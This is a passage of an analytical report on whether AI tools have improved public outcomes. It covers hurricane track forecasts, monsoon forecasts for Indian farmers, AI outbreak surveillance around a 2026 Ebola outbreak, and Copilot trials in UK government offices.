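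Intensity forecasts show the opposite pattern. After the adjustment, they were about as good as usual at one day and considerably better at long range. The raw errors were 37% larger than average at two days and 50% larger at five, but the baseline's errors were 40% and 90% larger. The Atlantic had 23 episodes of rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within a day, and these accounted for about a tenth of all forecasts.

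The US government sets the National Hurricane Center's performance goals in raw error. For two-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025, the goals were 52 nautical miles for track and 10 knots for intensity. The Center missed both, and missed the intensity goal by a wide margin. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin's *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (2025) ranks the same season among the Center's most skilful for intensity. An official who looked only at the goals could have concluded that forecasting got worse in the year AI came into use.

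Forecasters' track errors in the eastern Pacific that year were 15 to 30% below the five-year average, with record lows at every lead time from one day to five. The storms were somewhat easier to forecast than normal, but skill still rose, from 68.5% to 75.6% at three days and from 68.0% to 76.1% at five.

### DeepMind's model against the forecasters

Conventional weather models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. AI models instead learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, then apply this to current conditions. They run much faster, so forecasters can produce many versions of a forecast, called an ensemble, and see how much they differ. The Center scores the average of DeepMind's ensemble.

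These are the average track errors, in nautical miles, on the 2025 forecasts for which both were available:

| Lead time | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | East Pacific, official | East Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

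At three days in the Atlantic, the AI's average error in distance was 18% smaller, which is a lot for anyone deciding which counties to evacuate. At four days in the Pacific, it was 27% smaller. Cangialosi and colleagues describe the AI's Atlantic lead as slight, and it does look modest when measured as skill, about 77% against 72% at three days. These figures leave out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because DeepMind's model was not available at the start of the season.

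Human forecasters kept their advantage in predicting intensity. In the Atlantic, the AI and the official forecast were close, with the AI slightly more accurate at two days and the official forecast more accurate at five. In the Pacific, the official forecast was more accurate at every lead time. Forecasters also detected rapid intensification more often than any of the models available to them in real time.

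In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett, who led the National Hurricane Center's adoption of AI, said that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. That fairly describes the longer record, but in 2025 the official track forecasts were not more skilful than DeepMind's.

The exception seems to have continued in 2026. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (WPLG Local 10, 2026) cites preliminary figures for the season up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. In these figures, DeepMind's track errors at five days were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts, and the two were equally accurate on intensity. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind still led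 on track in both the Atlantic and the Pacific as of mid-October.

Most of that evidence must come from the Pacific. The Atlantic had only ten named storms and one hurricane, Isaias, in 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes. The Center published its 2025 verification at the end of March, so its 2026 figures are probably some months away.

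The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's in 2025, but it underestimated the strength of storms so badly that its intensity forecasts were worse than the simple baseline. Forecasters who trusted its intensity forecasts because AI models had predicted tracks well would have expected much weaker storms than arrived. The model's developers introduced a correction in August 2026.

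### Whether AI improved the official forecast

Nobody has observed how accurate the official forecasts would have been without DeepMind's model, so any estimate of its contribution rests on indirect evidence.

Forecasters received the AI's output and used it. Hogsett describes 2025 as an experimental year in which his colleagues tested the models and then, as they gained experience, consulted them alongside their other tools. The AI's errors tend to differ from those of physics-based models, so agreement between the two is informative. In the preview of the 2025 results, Cangialosi and colleagues write that AI ensembles, together with better regional hurricane models, gave forecasters the confidence to issue more aggressive intensity forecasts.

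Their main example is Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was still a 40-knot tropical storm, the Center predicted that it would strengthen rapidly to Category 4. Nearly three days before landfall, it predicted that Melissa would strike at Category 5, the highest category. The Center's track forecast four days out was off by only 11 nautical miles. According to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, DeepMind's model predicted the track about as well as the official forecast or slightly better. The official intensity forecast beat every model up to four days ahead, so the forecasters cannot simply have been copying the AI.

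The Center has long relied on consensus forecasts, which combine several models. Over 2023–25, official Atlantic track forecasts were about as skilful as the best consensus, but in 2025 they were better than all three main ones at every lead time up to four days. At two days the official error averaged 49.2 nautical miles, against 52.5 for the best consensus. Something helped forecasters improve on their usual guidance that year, and DeepMind's model is an obvious candidate. The Pacific results also suggest this, because official skill rose most at the longer lead times, where DeepMind's model had its largest advantage.

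The Atlantic results fit this explanation less well. Official skill rose most at four and five days, where DeepMind's model was barely better than the official forecast or slightly worse. At five days, the conventional European model was about as accurate as DeepMind's, and one consensus forecast was more accurate than both. Atlantic track errors were also slightly higher in 2025 than in 2024, before AI models entered the Center's operations. The long-term trend can be explained without AI, because forecasters had already cut one- to three-day Atlantic errors drastically over two decades with better observations and physics.

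The regional models also improved in 2025, and for the first time the Center sent an aircraft around two neighbouring weather systems on the same flight to collect data for the models. Hogsett declines to judge a new tool by single successes or failures. AI probably helped, more clearly in the Pacific than in the Atlantic, but the published figures are not enough to determine by how much.

The Center could directly measure how much AI guidance improves its forecasts by having a second forecaster prepare an unpublished forecast without it for a randomly chosen half of its forecast cycles. The test would not worsen public forecasts, but it would take several seasons because one storm can dominate a year's average.

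### Why forecasters do not simply copy the AI

The Center's track forecasts in 2025 would have been more accurate at most lead times if it had published DeepMind's forecast unchanged. It could not have known this in June. New models usually take years to refine, and promising ones can fail badly, as the European AI model did. But DeepMind's model has now led for two seasons, so the case for giving it more weight is much stronger.

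Isaias is the best argument for doing so. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first forecast that the storm would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. On 7 October, two days before landfall, the Center moved its forecast track east, towards the AI models, but *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the new track still lay west of DeepMind's. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. Lowry describes an analysis by the weather company HurriLab, which found that three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the landfall time to within a few hours, while the conventional ensembles were at least a day late. People planning an evacuation around the later time could have been caught on the road. Hogsett left the Center and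 founded HurriLab in June 2026, so he has a professional stake in these models' success, but Franklin's independent figures agree with the general picture.

Hurricane Lowell is a partial counterexample. On 4 September, Lowry (2026) reported in *Atlantic basin stormless over Labor Day weekend* that that day's DeepMind ensemble of 1,000 runs gave low odds that the storm's centre would pass within 75 miles of the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi. The Center's official forecast also took Lowell west of the main islands. Over the following days the track shifted east, and the storm sideswiped Kauaʻi. DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error of all, but its forecasts jumped back and forth between runs. The Center's forecasts moved east gradually, and Franklin judged that they settled on the right track sooner.

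Forecasters give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady. An emergency manager who orders an evacuation on Monday, cancels it on Tuesday and orders it again on Wednesday will probably lose public trust, even if each forecast was the best available at the time. Average error does not measure steadiness, but the Center also tracks how much its forecasts change from one cycle to the next, and an evaluation of AI's contribution should include that figure.

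### From a warning to action

Better forecasts reach the public partly through the forecast cone, the shaded area on a hurricane map that shows where the storm's centre may go. The Center sizes the cone so that it would have contained two-thirds of its track errors over the previous five years. At most lead times, the Atlantic cone shrank by up to 8% for 2026. If people base their preparations on the cone, a narrower one should mean that fewer of them prepare for a hurricane that misses them.

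Despite the long notice, Melissa killed 45 people in Jamaica and did $8.8 billion in damage there, by Reinhart's preliminary count. The storm tied the record for the strongest Atlantic landfall, and many more people might have died with a day's notice instead of three. Neither the death toll nor the forecast's accuracy is enough to show whether the warning saved lives. To judge that, we would need to know how many people moved to safety and how many would have moved after a later or vaguer warning.

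On the morning of 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued its highest-level warning for heavy rain in the province of Valencia. The regional government did not send an emergency alert to residents' phones until after eight in the evening, when water had already swept through many towns. More than 200 people died. The regional government blamed national agencies for giving it too little information during the day. The rain was also heavier than forecast, so a better forecast might have helped. But even if an AI model had supplied one that morning, the same officials would still have had to send the alert.

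Deciding on the response before the forecast arrives can reduce this dependence. Some aid agencies set a trigger, such as a given probability that a river will pass its danger level, and send people cash as soon as a forecast crosses it. Families can then buy food or move animals before the flood. Nobody has to be persuaded on the day, so the second and third steps are almost automatic, at least for the agency.

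Such schemes would be a good test of AI flood forecasts if researchers compared payments triggered by an AI forecast with payments triggered by the older method. Comparing villages that receive cash after an AI forecast with villages that receive nothing would mostly measure the value of cash. If the AI gave five days' notice instead of two, with the same rate of false alarms, its benefit would be whatever families managed to do with the three extra days. The extra time could help a farmer with cattle a great deal, but make little difference to someone who only needs to buy rice. False alarms would cost the agency money, though poor households would still benefit from the payment.

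### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Farmers in much of India must decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers. A team led from the University of Chicago had compared the available models and found that two AI models, Google's NeuralGCM and the European centre's AIFS, predicted the monsoon best. The team then blended the two models with India's historical rainfall records, according to *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth.

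In the forecast's first large test, the monsoon stalled for about 20 days on its way north, and the blended model predicted the pause. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* quotes the economist Michael Kremer, who estimates that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. Kremer co-founded Precision Development, a nonprofit that sends farmers advice by phone, and his figure is an estimate of likely returns rather than a measured result of the 2025 programme.

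Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* (2025) credits the programme with helping farmers decide when to plant, which crops to choose and whether to wait. Reaching 38 million phones is impressive, but finding out whether farmers planted differently because of the messages would require comparing them with similar farmers who received none.

Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, made that comparison with a different forecast. Their randomised trial covered 250 villages in the southern Indian state of Telangana, with about five farming households in each. According to J-PAL's summary, *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, 100 villages received a forecast, 50 were offered insurance against a late monsoon and 100 were the comparison group.

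The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research made the forecast using a method published in 2016, several years before the current AI weather models. The method predicts the start of the monsoon about 40 days ahead, and was right about 73% of the time when researchers tested it on past years. This was much better than what farmers had, because the only widely available long-range forecast of the monsoon's arrival was for Kerala, where the timing has little to do with the timing in the rest of India.

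The researchers first asked the farmers when they expected the rains, because whether a forecast is good or bad news depends on what a farmer already expects. An early monsoon means a longer and usually better growing season. In the year of the trial the forecast was for an average start, so farmers who had expected early rain should have cut back, and those who had expected late rain should have planted more.

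Farmers who received the monsoon forecast ended up with expectations 26% closer to the date the monsoon arrived. Among those who had expected it late, the forecast increased cultivated land by about 21% and made them 36% more likely to grow a cash crop. Those who had expected it early cultivated about 22% less land, though the fall in their overall farm investment was too small to distinguish from chance. Farmers whose expectations already matched the forecast changed nothing. An average over all the farmers would have hidden much of this, because the increases and cuts partly cancel out.

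The effect on income is much less certain. Floods in early July damaged many of the farms, so planting well did not lead to higher earnings as it usually does. Leaving out the flooded farms, Burlig and colleagues estimate that the former pessimists made about $493 more profit than similar farmers without the forecast, and the former optimists made about $341 less. Both estimates are imprecise.

The second figure weakens the claim that accurate information helps everyone. Planting less can be the right choice if it frees a family's time and money for something better, and more of these farmers seemed to run other businesses. But their business profits rose by only about $80, an estimate that is also compatible with no change. If the figures are roughly right, some farmers might have earned more by ignoring the forecast. However, farm profit is a poor measure of the whole decision because it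 may leave out the value to a family of avoiding work and risk.

Across all the farmers, food consumption per person was 7% higher in the forecast villages, and an index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, more than four times the effect of emergency loans in an earlier study. Both results are only just statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.040 and 0.048), so another trial could easily find a smaller effect. Forecasts are very cheap to distribute, so even a small gain per household could justify them.

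AI forecasts probably help some farmers, but this trial's results may not apply to the 2025 programme because the two differ in ways that could matter. The trial's forecast arrived early enough for farmers to rent land or change crops, whereas the 2025 prediction that Google highlights came 15 days ahead, when many of those choices may already be fixed. The researchers also delivered their forecast during a household visit, with a respected agricultural institute as a partner, which may have made it harder to ignore than a text message.

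### How far the evidence reaches

The table sets each case against the five steps that run from capable AI to a better outcome.

| Evidence | AI forecast? | Furthest step it supports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's hurricane tracks, 2025 and 2026 | Yes | Step 1: the AI gives good advice |
| The Hurricane Center's use of AI | Yes | Step 3: forecasters use it; step 4, a better official forecast, is likely but unproven |
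| Melissa's forecasts and deaths | Partly | Step 3, for forecasters; no comparison shows what the warning changed in Jamaica |
| Texts to 38 million Indian farmers | Yes | Step 2: the advice reaches the people who decide |
| Telangana trial | No | Step 5: farmers changed their planting and ate somewhat better |

The AI evidence is therefore strongest at the beginning of the chain, and the only case with evidence at the end did not use AI. India's agriculture ministry is well placed to study the whole chain. If it expands its messages to new districts, it could randomly choose which districts start first, then compare what farmers in the early and late districts plant, earn and eat.

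## Outbreak response times and the preparedness index tested by COVID-19

Public health officials measure how well a country copes with epidemics in two main ways. One is a composite index, which combines many features of the country's health system and government into one score, usually before any crisis. The other is elapsed time, the number of days a real outbreak takes to pass from one stage to the next, such as from the first infection to the first official report.

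COVID-19 tested the best-known composite index of preparedness within months of its publication. After corrections for undercounting and age, countries with high scores had fewer deaths than others, although they at first appeared to have more. Much of this advantage may come from wealth. Response times are a better measure for detecting an effect of AI. AI systems now scan the world's news for signs of outbreaks, but there is little evidence that they have shortened response times.

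### How the index turned 140 questions into a score

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019. According to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, the index covers 195 countries and has 140 questions, organised into 85 sub-indicators, 34 indicators and six categories. The categories are prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the political and economic risks a country faces.

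Each indicator has a weight within its category. Immunisation makes up 19.5% of the prevention score, for example, and oversight of research that could be misused makes up 14.4%. A ten-point gain on immunisation therefore adds about two points to a country's prevention score.

The preparedness index's questions are mostly about what a country has, such as laboratories, trained epidemiologists and emergency plans. On this basis, the United States ranked first in the world and the United Kingdom second. By the end of 2020, both had some of the highest reported COVID-19 death rates among large rich countries.

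### Scores against deaths

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' preparedness scores with their reported COVID-19 deaths per million up to July 2020. If preparedness had protected people, the correlation should have been clearly negative. It was instead positive, at 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts rate a country's preparedness. Neither score predicted how soon a country would detect its first case.

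Reported deaths are a poor test, however, because a country can only report the COVID-19 deaths it detects. For example, if a well-prepared country had 1,000 deaths per million and recorded 900, while a badly prepared one had 1,500 and recorded 500, the official figures would make the well-prepared country look almost twice as bad. Age distorts the comparison in the same direction, since COVID-19 mostly killed old people and high-scoring countries tend to have older populations.

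*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* applied the two corrections one after the other, holding countries' pre-pandemic income constant. The table shows the change in the death rate 300 days after a country's first case associated with each extra 10% on the index, expressed as a ratio. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths.

| Measure of deaths | Ratio | 95% interval |
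|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

The fully corrected figure means about 10% fewer deaths, although the interval extends to 1.00, which would mean no effect. The relation was stronger early on, with a ratio of 0.84 after 100 days.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. After they adjusted for age, the great majority of well-prepared countries had lower mortality than less prepared ones, according to the GHS Index's own summary. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so they had an interest in defending the index, but a neutral analyst would probably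 also have used excess deaths and adjusted for age.

The result also depends on when the comparison stops. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of +0.52). There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates (−0.55).

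A harder problem for the index is that its scores may reflect general differences between rich and poorer countries. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from the 2021 edition with excess deaths in 59 countries. Across all of them, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies averaged 58 points and emerging ones 47, and within each group the relation was weaker and, in most years, not statistically significant.

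Splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes any real effect harder to detect, so this result does not show that preparedness is useless. Together, the studies suggest that the index measures something that helped, but they do not establish how much of it was epidemic preparedness.

### Other national indices as signs of an AI effect

Other composite indices probably have the same problem. The World Bank's Government Effectiveness score, for example, combines surveys and expert ratings of a country's public services, civil service and policymaking. Rich countries tend to score well on it and to adopt AI early, so a chart of AI use against government effectiveness would show a strong correlation even if AI had not made any government more effective.

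Following each country over time would remove the effect of fixed differences between countries. But the score changes slowly, and an election or a recession could easily change it more than a few years of AI use would. For most of the score's history, the Bank also set the world average to zero every year, so an AI that improved every government equally would not have changed any country's score.

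Adopting AI could also raise some indices by itself. One of the preparedness index's detection indicators is real-time surveillance, so a ministry might gain points by buying an AI system that never finds an outbreak sooner. The index would then fail the first of the four tests for an indicator, that it should measure the quality it stands for.

The index's component scores may be more useful than its total. In Jang and colleagues' 2021 analysis, only two of the six categories, one of them early detection, were significantly related to excess deaths. Detection can be measured more directly, though, by counting the days between the start of an outbreak and its detection.

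### The 7-1-7 target

In 2021, public health experts proposed a common standard for the speed of outbreak response, which the World Health Organization (WHO) developed with the nonprofit Resolve to Save Lives. Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026), in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness*, define its three intervals:

- **Detection:** no more than 7 days from the outbreak's emergence until any source first records it.
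- **Notification:** no more than 1 day from detection until the responsible health authority is formally told.
- **Response:** no more than 7 days from notification until the last of seven early actions is complete. These include an investigation, laboratory confirmation, infection control and telling the public about the risk.

The table shows how often real outbreaks have met it.

| Outbreaks | Number | Detection | Notification | Response | All three |
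|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five-country study | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | a minority |
| 18 countries, reported in 2025 | 148 | 62% | 75% | 47% | 28% |
| Cambodia, 2023–25 | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% |
| Thailand, 2024–25 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

The shares in the first row come from *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, as cited by Kayiwa and colleagues. The second row comes from *From 18 countries to yours* (2025) by the 7-1-7 Alliance, a group that helps countries adopt the target. The Cambodia figures come from *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, and the Thailand figures come from *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. The last column is much lower than the others because a single late step means missing the whole target.

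These rates partly depend on which diseases a country has. In Thailand, officials responded on time to 99% of outbreaks of dangerous diseases but detected only 71% of them on time. Elsewhere, the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* found that 23% of outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases met the full target, compared with 40% of other outbreaks. A country's rate could therefore rise because it had less measles that year, even if its health service had not improved. The data also omit undetected outbreaks, and the Alliance's *7-1-7 Global Data Dashboard* relies on figures that contributors volunteer.

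The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) describes where delays arose in Cambodia, Liberia, South Sudan, Thailand and Zambia. In every country except Liberia, patients sought care late. Health workers in several countries did not suspect the right disease, and responders lacked money, transport or laboratory capacity. The first five-country study likewise found most bottlenecks below the national level, often in clinics.

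Software that scans the news can directly shorten few of these delays. It could pick up a local radio report of unexplained deaths before any clinic had made a diagnosis, but it would not fix a lack of fuel or laboratory equipment. In the 18-country data, the weakest of the three steps was the response, which comes after the authorities have learned of the outbreak.

### What AI surveillance has changed

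The most widely used system for this kind of scanning is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which WHO and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed. It gathers news reports, social media posts and official web pages, then sorts them by disease, place and other categories. Health officers read the articles that pass their filters and decide which to investigate. In 2025 WHO launched a second version with more AI analysis. According to *Public health round-up*, more than 110 member states use the system, and the upgrade enables faster identification of outbreaks.

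The largest reported improvement is in Africa. In an interview for ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), Etien Luc Koua, who manages health emergency surveillance for WHO in the region, said that epidemic intelligence had cut detection time from seven days to two. EIOS is now used in 44 of the region's 47 countries. But the reported drop comes from a before-and-after comparison, and Koua also describes phone-based alert systems, shared case databases and more laboratories, any of which could account for part of the change.

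Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*, matched 15 events that South Korea's disease agency had recorded between June and October 2023 with WHO's official postings. The agency found eight of them through EIOS, on average 20 days before WHO posted them, and learned of the other seven from WHO.

Twenty days is a long lead, but it isn't clear that EIOS produced it. WHO may know about an outbreak for some time before it publishes a notice, and Korean officers might have seen the same news stories without the system. A better test would compare the date they learned of an outbreak through EIOS with the date they would have heard about it otherwise.

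Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, describe a two-week test in July 2023 at Germany's national public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute. An officer screened the institute's usual 56 EIOS sources while an evaluator screened more than 1,000. The wider list captured signals a median of half a day earlier. On the day of screening, it contained 16 of the 20 signals the institute reported, compared with 15 for the usual list.

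The institute then took longer than half a day to pass the information on. The median time from capturing a signal to including it in a report was two days, or one day excluding weekends and other days off. When the researchers asked six officers whether signals from EIOS led to public health action, two agreed, two disagreed and two were neutral. The officers understood "action" differently, and some counted just telling the right people as action.

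The German test shows a slightly shorter interval, but it compared a long list of sources with a short one on the same software, before the 2025 upgrade. No published study appears to compare detection with and without AI for the same outbreaks, let alone the time to a completed response. Studies of other AI systems mostly report counts. For example, *Global Epidemiology of Outbreaks of Unknown Cause Identified by Open-Source Intelligence, 2020–2022* (Honeyman, Gurdasani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI system called EPIWATCH to describe 310 such outbreaks. That may be useful for studying where unexplained illness occurs, but it doesn't show that anybody responded sooner.

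EIOS could supply much of the missing evidence. Health agencies could record when each alert arrived, when an officer acted on it and when the same news came through official channels. For outbreaks that laboratories later confirmed, the time between the officer's action and the official news would be the most time EIOS could have saved. Agencies could also calculate the false-alarm rate if they recorded the alerts that proved false.

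### More alerts and more false alarms

In Germany, the extra sources added mostly irrelevant articles. The wider list contained 35,546 articles, compared with 1,138 in the usual list, and useful signals per thousand articles fell from 13.2 to 0.5. The institute would have had to screen more than 34,000 additional articles to find one more signal. South Korea's officers started with 99,945 articles, kept 2,844 as possible signals and ended up with 425 events.

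Current language models could probably discard most of these articles with little effort, so this work may already be shrinking. A false alarm that survives the filters takes much more work, because somebody has to travel to the place, take samples and test them. An earlier evaluation, *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022), tested EIOS and another system, HealthMap, against known influenza outbreaks in 24 countries. Its results suggest that false alarms were common in some countries and rare in others. The share of EIOS alerts that matched a real outbreak ranged from none in Costa Rica to all of them in Iran. Only 22 of the 238 outbreaks in the data were detected within two weeks of their start.

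Those results come from older software and from influenza, which may attract less press attention than an unfamiliar disease. But events in central Africa in 2026 showed that it can be impossible to tell whether an alarm was false.

In March and April, BEACON, an AI-assisted surveillance programme based at Boston University, reported four signals of illness resembling Ebola in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026) followed up on them in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*. Initial tests were negative for three of the signals, and the results for the fourth never became public. In Burundi, laboratories tested samples from a cluster of 35 patients, five of whom died, for more than 200 pathogens and found none. No public report gave a confirmed cause for any of the four signals.

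In May, laboratories confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola, in the Congolese province of Ituri. Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim that any of the four signals was part of this outbreak, and one came from a distant part of the country. If all four had other causes, an evaluator would count them as false alarms for Ebola. But if the first was an early Bundibugyo case, BEACON reported the outbreak 67 days before the government declared it. No one appears to have completed the tests needed to determine the causes.

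### Why earlier detection may not have brought an earlier response

The Ituri outbreak shows how time saved at one stage can be lost at the next. These were the main dates in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February | The outbreak begins, according to later genetic evidence |
| About 24 April | First case known to investigators in May, a health worker |
| 30 April | A laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, tests the first samples for Ebola; they are negative |
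| 5 May | WHO receives an alert about an unknown illness with high mortality |
| 13 May | A rapid response team investigates in depth |
| 15 May | The national laboratory in Kinshasa confirms Bundibugyo virus; the government declares an outbreak |

Most of these dates come from WHO (2026). Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026) reports the start in February and says that health workers mistook some early cases for malaria and typhoid. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, head of the national laboratory, gives the date of the first tests in WNYC's *Ebola testing has improved in DRC but still isn't nearly enough*.

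The Bunia laboratory's test could not detect this species of the virus. In a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline, Muyembe said that the laboratory set the negative samples aside when it should have sent them to Kinshasa. When samples were finally sent, they arrived at 17°C instead of 4°C and in quantities too small for the full range of tests.

If an AI system had raised the alert on 30 April, five days earlier, the effect would have depended on what was delaying the confirmation.

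| | What happened | Alert 5 days earlier, laboratory still stuck | Alert 5 days earlier, every later step also moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known case to alert | 11 days | 6 days | 6 days |
| Alert to confirmation | 10 days | 15 days | 10 days |
| Total | 21 days | 21 days | 16 days |

In the middle column, detection takes 6 days from the first known case instead of 11, which would meet the seven-day target. The total does not change because samples still wait in Bunia for a test that can identify the virus. An evaluator who looked only at detection would credit the AI with a large gain.

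The case in the last column is also possible. The alert of 5 May brought a response team to the area, and an earlier alert might have brought it sooner and led someone to question the negative tests. But local health workers had already suspected Ebola strongly enough to test for it by 30 April, and this did not get the samples to Kinshasa. As in the Valencia floods, people had reason for concern before the responsible institution acted. The laboratory delay therefore seems at least as important as the late alert.

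Nuzzo (2026) similarly concludes in *Known pathogen, unprepared system* that gaps in the arrangements for using existing tests delayed both recognition and response, even though scientists had known about the virus for nearly two decades. After the declaration, health authorities installed portable testing machines in the affected area, which WHO Africa credits with drastically reducing testing times. This removed a delay that better news scanning would not have shortened.

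The result also depends heavily on the starting date. The alert took 11 days counted from the first known case, but more than two months counted from February. Investigators usually work out the true start long afterwards, so a country can appear to have detected an outbreak quickly mainly because nobody has looked hard for earlier cases.

Neighbouring Uganda met all three targets against the same virus in the same month. Kayiwa and colleagues count from 8 May, when the first confirmed patient crossed the border. A community leader alerted the head of the health service on 14 May, the health authority received formal notification that day, and responders completed the last early action on 16 May. By 8 July Uganda had 20 confirmed cases, only five of them from transmission inside the country.

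Uganda did not depend on an AI alert for this. It had nearly twenty years of experience with similar outbreaks, trained teams ready to travel, and a laboratory that could identify the virus. Conditions were also easier than in Ituri, where armed conflict kept response teams away from some communities. Informal warnings from across the border had also alerted Ugandan officials. The people who ran the response wrote the review, so they may have judged their own work too favorably, though the small number of local infections supports their account.

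The international response to the outbreak in the Congo was fast once laboratories had identified the virus. Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, count 12 days between the first report to WHO and the declaration of an international emergency, compared with 138 days in the West African epidemic of 2014–16. But the Bundibugyo virus had by then been spreading for about three months, and there was no licensed vaccine for it. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in the Congo by 2 December. Health workers were still following up only 79 to 84% of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95%, because of insecurity, a lack of transport and fear in the affected communities.

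## Office assistants in government and the difference between time saved and better work

Minutes saved in a government office can be lost again, much as the laboratory in the Ituri Ebola outbreak lost days that an earlier alert might have saved. Since 2024, governments have been giving civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. It drafts emails, summarises meetings and answers questions about a user's own files. Most of the staff who tried it thought it saved them time.

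Government staff who say AI office assistants save them time are probably right, though the best-known estimates of the time saved look too high. The evidence that their work improved is much weaker, and none of the trials tracked how the saved time affected decisions.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

The UK government gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in twelve organisations for a trial in the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days over a working year. This figure comes from users' own estimates rather than from timing their work. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 users answered a survey about how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, with options from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts took the middle of each range and counted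 the top one as 60 minutes.

An official who lost ten minutes a day correcting Copilot's drafts had to give the same answer as someone who saved nothing. But some people in the top group may have saved well over an hour. Respondents also seem to have been keener than average. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If everyone who didn't answer saved nothing, the average would fall to about nine minutes. That is surely too pessimistic, but we can't tell from the survey by how much. Microsoft itself calls the trial a "user perception study" in *AI Data Drop*.

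The Department for Work and Pensions made a better comparison in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). It surveyed 1,716 of its 3,549 licence holders and 2,535 colleagues without licences, then adjusted for differences in grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. Its main estimate is that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

The 19-minute figure is hard to compare with the 26 minutes, because it appears to be an average across tasks and not a daily total. The department estimated savings of 26 minutes for searching and 25 minutes for email, which together already exceed 19. The savings for all eight tasks add up to about two and a half hours a day, yet only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour. People may give larger estimates when they consider one task at a time. The licences also went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and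 nobody had measured their work before the trial, so the adjustment may not have removed all the difference between enthusiasts and everyone else.

### Discarded drafts and extra work

The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 licences in the cross-government trial and was more careful about what it counted as time saved. About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff, according to *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department asked them all to keep a diary for a week in November 2024. Only 32% returned a usable diary, and volunteers wrote 82% of those 300 diaries.

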